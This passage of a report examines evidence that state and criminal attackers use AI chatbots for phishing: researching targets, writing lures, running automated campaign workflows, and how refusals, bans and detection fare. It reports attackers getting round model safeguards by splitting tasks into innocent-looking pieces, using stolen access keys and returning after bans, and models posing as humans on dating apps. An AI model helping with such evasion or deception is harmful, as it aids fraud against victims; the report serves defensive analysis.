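| RedKitten, possibly Iran | Recorded Future | Wrote malware | Unknown | Killing of protesters in Iran |

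### Research on targets

The most direct link between a chatbot and a phishing campaign involves a group called UNC6418, which used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6418 phish all of those accounts. Gemini therefore probably helped the attackers choose their recipients. Google doesn't report that Gemini wrote the emails, or that anyone fell for them.

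The link is weaker for Temp.HEX, a Chinese group that used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on people in Pakistan and elsewhere. Its next campaign included "similar targets" in Pakistan, which could mean the research was useful or just that the group was already interested in Pakistan.

APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get that person to respond. It also looked up official email addresses, researched possible business partners to find a believable reason for writing, and translated messages. This is the groundwork for what Google calls "rapport-building phishing", in which the attacker holds a friendly conversation before sending anything harmful. During the Iran war, the group TA453 used a similar approach on a US think tank, posing as a British researcher.

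UNC2970 usually poses as a corporate recruiter. It asked Gemini about security and defence companies, their technical jobs and what those jobs paid. Google acknowledges that this activity is hard to tell apart from ordinary professional research.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) published another *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* with more examples of this kind. Attackers had asked models to work out who reported to whom in the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, which would help them write to people with access to money or sensitive data. One attacker asked for the exact make and model of a target's computer and for photos of the person using it.

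The "Silver Lining Playbook" users asked ChatGPT which US states had the most federal agencies and officials, and asked about particular Americans' interests and past interviews. Claiming to belong to a consulting firm in Hong Kong, they wrote emails offering US state officials and policy analysts well-paid advisory work. In one case they uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile and told ChatGPT to use them to personalise the email. Researchers had automated almost the same steps in the 101-person experiment. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the users had sent any of the emails, and saw no sign that anyone had replied.

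None of these accounts includes a click rate. A spy who spends a week targeting one official may succeed much more or less often than the automated emails in Braunschweig did.

### Fluent emails and long conversations

The Chinese-speaking users that OpenAI banned in 2025 were interested in Taiwan's chip industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They asked ChatGPT for short, polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese from invented academics, conference organisers or people in industry. Then they asked for small changes, such as a different tone, a regional term or the name of a particular institution.

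Despite this care, the attackers left implausible contact details in the signatures. OpenAI concluded that they gained fluency and speed from the model, but no new offensive capability.

Some of these emails probably reached their targets. According to OpenAI's separate page on the case, *Cyber Operation* (2025), at least one of the users registered for ChatGPT with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. That connects the account to a real campaign, but it doesn't match any particular email to a ChatGPT request.

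The activity overlapped with that of a group security researchers call UTA0388. CyCraft's *Attacking Asia with AI* says the group collected addresses from websites and contact lists, including those of former employees and some that were only templates. CyCraft says this is consistent with the use of a language model or an automated scraping tool. A careful person wouldn't write to a template address, so some automation seems likely, but a simple scraper without AI would make the same mistake.

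Scammers used ChatGPT mainly to translate. One operation, probably in Cambodia, sent text messages inviting Americans to join investment groups on WhatsApp. Anyone who joined saw half a dozen fictitious people discussing their investments. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI knows that this operation reached people because one of its investigators received a text.

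In "Date Bait", a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating agency and passed Indonesian men on to human scammers, who used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. The scam may have had hundreds of victims a month, but that estimate comes mostly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify it.

A larger case shows that a model can help carry on long conversations with thousands of people. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on a network of dating apps that claimed to be fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most 94 per person. The studio still had to hire real people for video calls.

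A small gang could not hold thousands of personal conversations at once without a language model. This ability helps less with phishing timed to news, because a false evacuation notice has to work the first time someone reads it, while a scammer in a long conversation can spend weeks building trust before asking for money.

### Models that run the campaign

In most of these cases, attackers got text or information from the model and did the rest themselves. But the operators of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, built AI workflows that researched and registered domains, set up the servers for phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for victims. People mostly stepped in to improve the instructions. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the operation to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard.

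The workflows also checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, and rebuilt it if they did. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, many connected to Ukraine or drones. The attackers stole mail from at least eight organisations after tricking people into approving a login. Their known lures included fake software updates, which don't depend on the news.

Workflows like these might shorten the slowest stages of news-timed phishing. In the invented flood case, writing took three of the twelve hours, and arranging the domain, page and accounts took the other nine. A model that only writes can't do much to shorten those nine hours. Anthropic doesn't report how long GTG-20006 needed to set up a new phishing campaign, so the time saved is unknown.

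Other attackers are also leaving more of the work to AI. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that criminals now use AI to direct real attacks, which state-sponsored groups had earlier tried as an experiment. It also says criminals can buy access to platforms with the AI built in. In November, Acronis reported that BOSSAI, the system of 12 AI agents that one operator used in 11 countries, had targeted Taiwan's emergency services. Acronis's summary of the case doesn't mention phishing.

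Taiwan's government had suffered another AI-assisted attack in July. According to SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, the attacker mapped 21 connected systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records in about four days. Some news reports called the attack fully autonomous, but many security experts would not call it that. The attack shows how quickly AI can help an attacker move through computer systems, which is a different problem from convincing someone to believe an email.

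### A list of dead protesters

The best example of AI in a news-timed attack comes from Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026. A group, which the security firm HarfangLab named RedKitten, targeted human rights activists and organisations with Excel files. It presented the files as forensic records of protesters killed between 22 December and 20 January, but the data were apparently invented. Opening a file installed malware.

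HarfangLab, whose work Recorded Future summarises, published its findings before the end of January, so the attackers must have worked quickly. It found several traces of a language model in the code and judged that the group had used AI to build the campaign fast, but that AI "could not compensate" for the hasty assembly and the attackers' lack of technical understanding.

HarfangLab found traces of AI use in the malware but not in the list of names. A model could easily have produced the list too, since inventing hundreds of plausible records by hand is slow. If the group, unlike the hackers behind the Maduro archive, wrote its malware from scratch after the killings, AI may have saved it days.

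Recorded Future infers more broadly that groups aligned with Iran are "very likely" using AI-generated content in lures about the 2026 war. Its examples include a fake copy of Israel's missile warning app and emails sent from a hijacked account at Iraq's foreign ministry, but it identifies no AI-written text in either. It attributes the emails to the Iranian group APT34, while Proofpoint attributed them to TA402, which appears to work for Hamas. In the same passage it cites the 130% rise in malicious email to the Gulf, most of which seems to have been invoices and other business messages.

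The inference may still be right. Iranian groups have used models for phishing since at least 2024, and they probably didn't stop for a war. Recorded Future also notes that Iran's internet blackouts left big gaps in what outsiders could see.

Two other cases involved news, but neither user is reported to have used a particular event as a lure. Anthropic banned an Iranian user, GTG-30006, who had used Claude to build a phishing portal and pages for delivering malware to people in Iran, some of them under an invented Farsi news brand. Such a site could carry any story in that day's news, but Anthropic saw the user building and testing tools, not running live attacks. One of the users that OpenAI suspected of links to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT for a daily summary of breaking news relevant to China, including the Dalai Lama's birthday. Attackers later used that birthday as a lure for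 Tibetans, but OpenAI describes the summaries as research and doesn't connect them to phishing.

### "Essential tools" without new capabilities

Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that language models had become "essential tools" for government-backed groups, which used them for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing lures quickly. It had not yet seen these groups achieve a breakthrough that would fundamentally change the threat. Four months earlier, OpenAI had described the gains more modestly, as "incremental efficiency in existing workflows".

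These judgements are compatible, because a tool can be essential to a job without making a new kind of work possible, as a spreadsheet is for an accountant. But "essential" is stronger than the evidence supports, because nobody has shown that these groups would struggle without a model. In 2022, governments on several continents produced well-tailored lures about Ukraine without one.

The absence of new capabilities isn't very reassuring either. Phishing is an old technique, and an attacker could do far more harm with it by writing ten times as many good emails or writing in a new language, neither of which would count as a new capability.

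By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers' use of AI on an "industrial scale". Its main new evidence was a program criminals had written to exploit a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, though probably not Gemini. The code was unusually tidy and full of explanations, and it included an invented severity score. This was a real change in hacking, but the May findings on phishing mostly extend the earlier ones about researching targets. Google still saw no breakthrough in influence operations. It also noted that attackers, like everyone else, most often used AI for research and solving technical problems.

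Anthropic took a stronger view in September, writing that none of the hacking operations it described had depended on an entirely new technique, but that "the economics of the attacks have changed". One person could now run a campaign that used to take a team, and some break-ins took only two or three hours. Anthropic tried to judge how much AI had helped the attackers by the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it had no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. It also warns that it picked the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical.

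Later evidence has strengthened the case that AI reduces the work involved in attacks, mainly in breaking into systems. For phishing lures, OpenAI's 2025 description still fits most of what the companies have published. The important exception is GTG-20006, where AI saved work on much more than the writing.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the one attempt to count uses of AI across many attackers. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware. Between the first and second halves of that period, phishing fell by 8.6%, while the share of accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

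The data are too weak to show that phishing fell because attackers moved on to more significant uses, which is how the law firm Mishcon de Reya interprets the fall in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activities they knew in some detail, and 80% of those accounts had used Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Someone who asks a chatbot for one polite email would leave much less to investigate. Phishers could also have switched to another company's model, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

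### Refusals and bans

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, scan conversations for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. OpenAI wrote that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests. Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from GTG-30006.

Refusals are less reliable when a request looks innocent. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be ordinary work or part of an attack. Writing an evacuation notice is one such task, since a county employee might legitimately ask for one and the request wouldn't show that the link will lead to a fake login page. The dating apps posed a similar problem for Claude, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and none revealed the fraud.

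For this reason, the companies also look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic concedes that this didn't always work, and that its safeguards were less consistent when GTG-30006 split its project into smaller tasks. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google disabled the accounts of the groups it caught and used what it learned to improve its detection systems and Gemini.

Banned users often return. A Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024 was using ChatGPT again in 2025. Instead of using their own account, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made the activity appear to come from those customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that some attackers register new accounts automatically and abuse free trials.

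How quickly a company bans the attacker matters most in a news-timed attack. An attacker who needs one flood notice is done with the model in a few minutes, so a ban the following week can only hinder the next campaign. In published cases, companies rarely say how long the attacker had been active before they noticed. A refusal works immediately, but the attacker can then copy the county's real notice.

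### What each observer can't see

An AI company sees what its users ask for but usually not what they do with the answer, while an email provider sees the message but not how the sender wrote it. Linking a request to an email requires matching an address, a phrase or a target across both sets of records, as Google did with UNC6418.

Each AI company also sees only the activity on its own service, and attackers often use several. The Chinese-speaking attackers who used OpenAI's service looked into automating more of their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI couldn't find out whether they did. The dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. In cases like these, a company may see a few harmless-looking pieces of a much larger fraud.

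Open models are even harder to observe, because attackers can run them on their own computers, where no company can read their requests or ban them. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that the attackers in July used eight such models. AI companies rarely report attackers using AI for news-timed lures, but the practice may be more common than their reports suggest, because the most careful attackers may not appear in the evidence at all.

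Criminal services that advertise their own private models may still be visible to AI companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that one of them, Xanthorox, relied on commercial models, so the providers of those models had some chance of noticing the misuse.

The companies also have an interest in what their reports conclude. A security firm sells protection, and a frightening account of AI can help it find customers. An AI company may want to show that it catches attackers, that its models are powerful and that they do little harm, and these aims can bias its conclusions in different directions. For example, Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) reports that Anthropic had blocked attempts to write tailored phishing emails. Blocked attempts are evidence of what attackers want, but they don't show how many others succeeded.

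None of this makes the findings false, and some go against the publisher's interest, such as Anthropic's admission that its safeguards were inconsistent. Specific, checkable findings deserve the most weight, for example a list of accounts that a group looked up and then phished.

### How much malicious email do models write?

The counts above aren't enough to answer this. The figure of 832 counts accounts, and one user might generate a single email or a million. Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June 2026, but it sorted them by features such as attachment type and technique, which don't show who or what wrote them.

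A direct estimate would need a detector that labels each email as written by a person or a model. All such detectors make mistakes, so the share they flag isn't the true share. If the error rates are known, there is a simple correction:

share written by models = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 1,250 of 10,000 malicious emails, or 12.5%. If it catches 80% of model-written emails and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, the true share of model-written emails is (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 10%. But if it wrongly flags 10% of human-written emails, the share is only 3.6%, and if it wrongly flags 2%, the share is 13.5%. An estimate published without error rates is very hard to interpret, especially when the share is small.

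Researchers could measure an AI-text detector's false alarms on emails from before ChatGPT, since people wrote nearly all of them. Measuring how often it catches AI-written emails is harder because attackers change their text. In several operations that OpenAI disrupted, users removed long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI, or told ChatGPT to leave them out. In one case this garbled a sentence in a published article.

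Many fraudulent emails are too short for any detector to tell whether a language model wrote them. In business email compromise, the fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for money or information. Microsoft found that around 90% of the opening messages were generic lines such as "Are you at your desk?", which look the same whether a person or a model writes them.

A news-timed lure can also contain AI-written text even though the attacker never used AI. If a county uses a model to draft its real evacuation notice and an attacker copies it, a detector might correctly label the fake as AI-written. A high share of AI-written email would show only that attackers find models convenient, not that the emails work any better.

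### What the Tycoon2FA takedown did to volume

Many attackers also rent the fake login pages they send victims to, and the systems behind those pages, from criminal services. Tycoon2FA was one of the largest of these services. In early March 2026, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit led an operation against its infrastructure. Phishing linked to the service had averaged 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025. By June 2026 it had fallen 92%, to 1.2 million, and no other service had replaced Tycoon2FA at a similar scale.

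The operation cost Tycoon2FA's customers infrastructure, including the protection of Cloudflare, an internet company whose service had made the fake pages harder to scan and remove. It didn't affect their access to language models, and they could write emails just as easily in June as in February, so a lack of good text can't explain the fall.

The 92% figure somewhat exaggerates the effect of the takedown. Microsoft's monthly percentage changes imply a February volume of about 8.7 million, so the volume had already dropped by more than 40% from its 2025 average before the operation began. It still fell by about 86% from February to June.

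Tycoon2FA was also a small part of all phishing, and most attackers evidently had other infrastructure. Even 15.1 million messages a month is about 0.6% of the 2.5 billion that Microsoft now detects in an average month. Tycoon2FA's decline accounts for only a percent or two of the drop in the total from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June.

The effect was probably greater on attacks whose phishing pages first make visitors prove they are human, a step that keeps out automated scanners. The fake missile alert in the Gulf used a page like this. Tycoon2FA was behind 76% of such sites in December 2025, and attacks of this type fell by more than 81% between March and June. This is good evidence that infrastructure can limit the number of attacks, at least when many attackers depend on the same supplier.

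An attacker with working infrastructure can send email very fast without AI. On 1 June, Microsoft saw a fraudster email more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in two hours and 44 minutes. The emails asked for customers' payment records or for a change to an executive's bank details. An ordinary script filled in the names and sent the emails through Amazon's bulk-mail service. Many went to shared addresses such as "payroll". Microsoft credits automation and doesn't mention a language model.

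At that rate, sending the 10,000 false evacuation notices would take about 25 minutes. A model would have saved the fraudster little time in replacing the payroll text with a flood notice. The fraudster had probably already done the slower work, since the script needed tens of thousands of addresses and a domain that would pass the usual checks for forged email.
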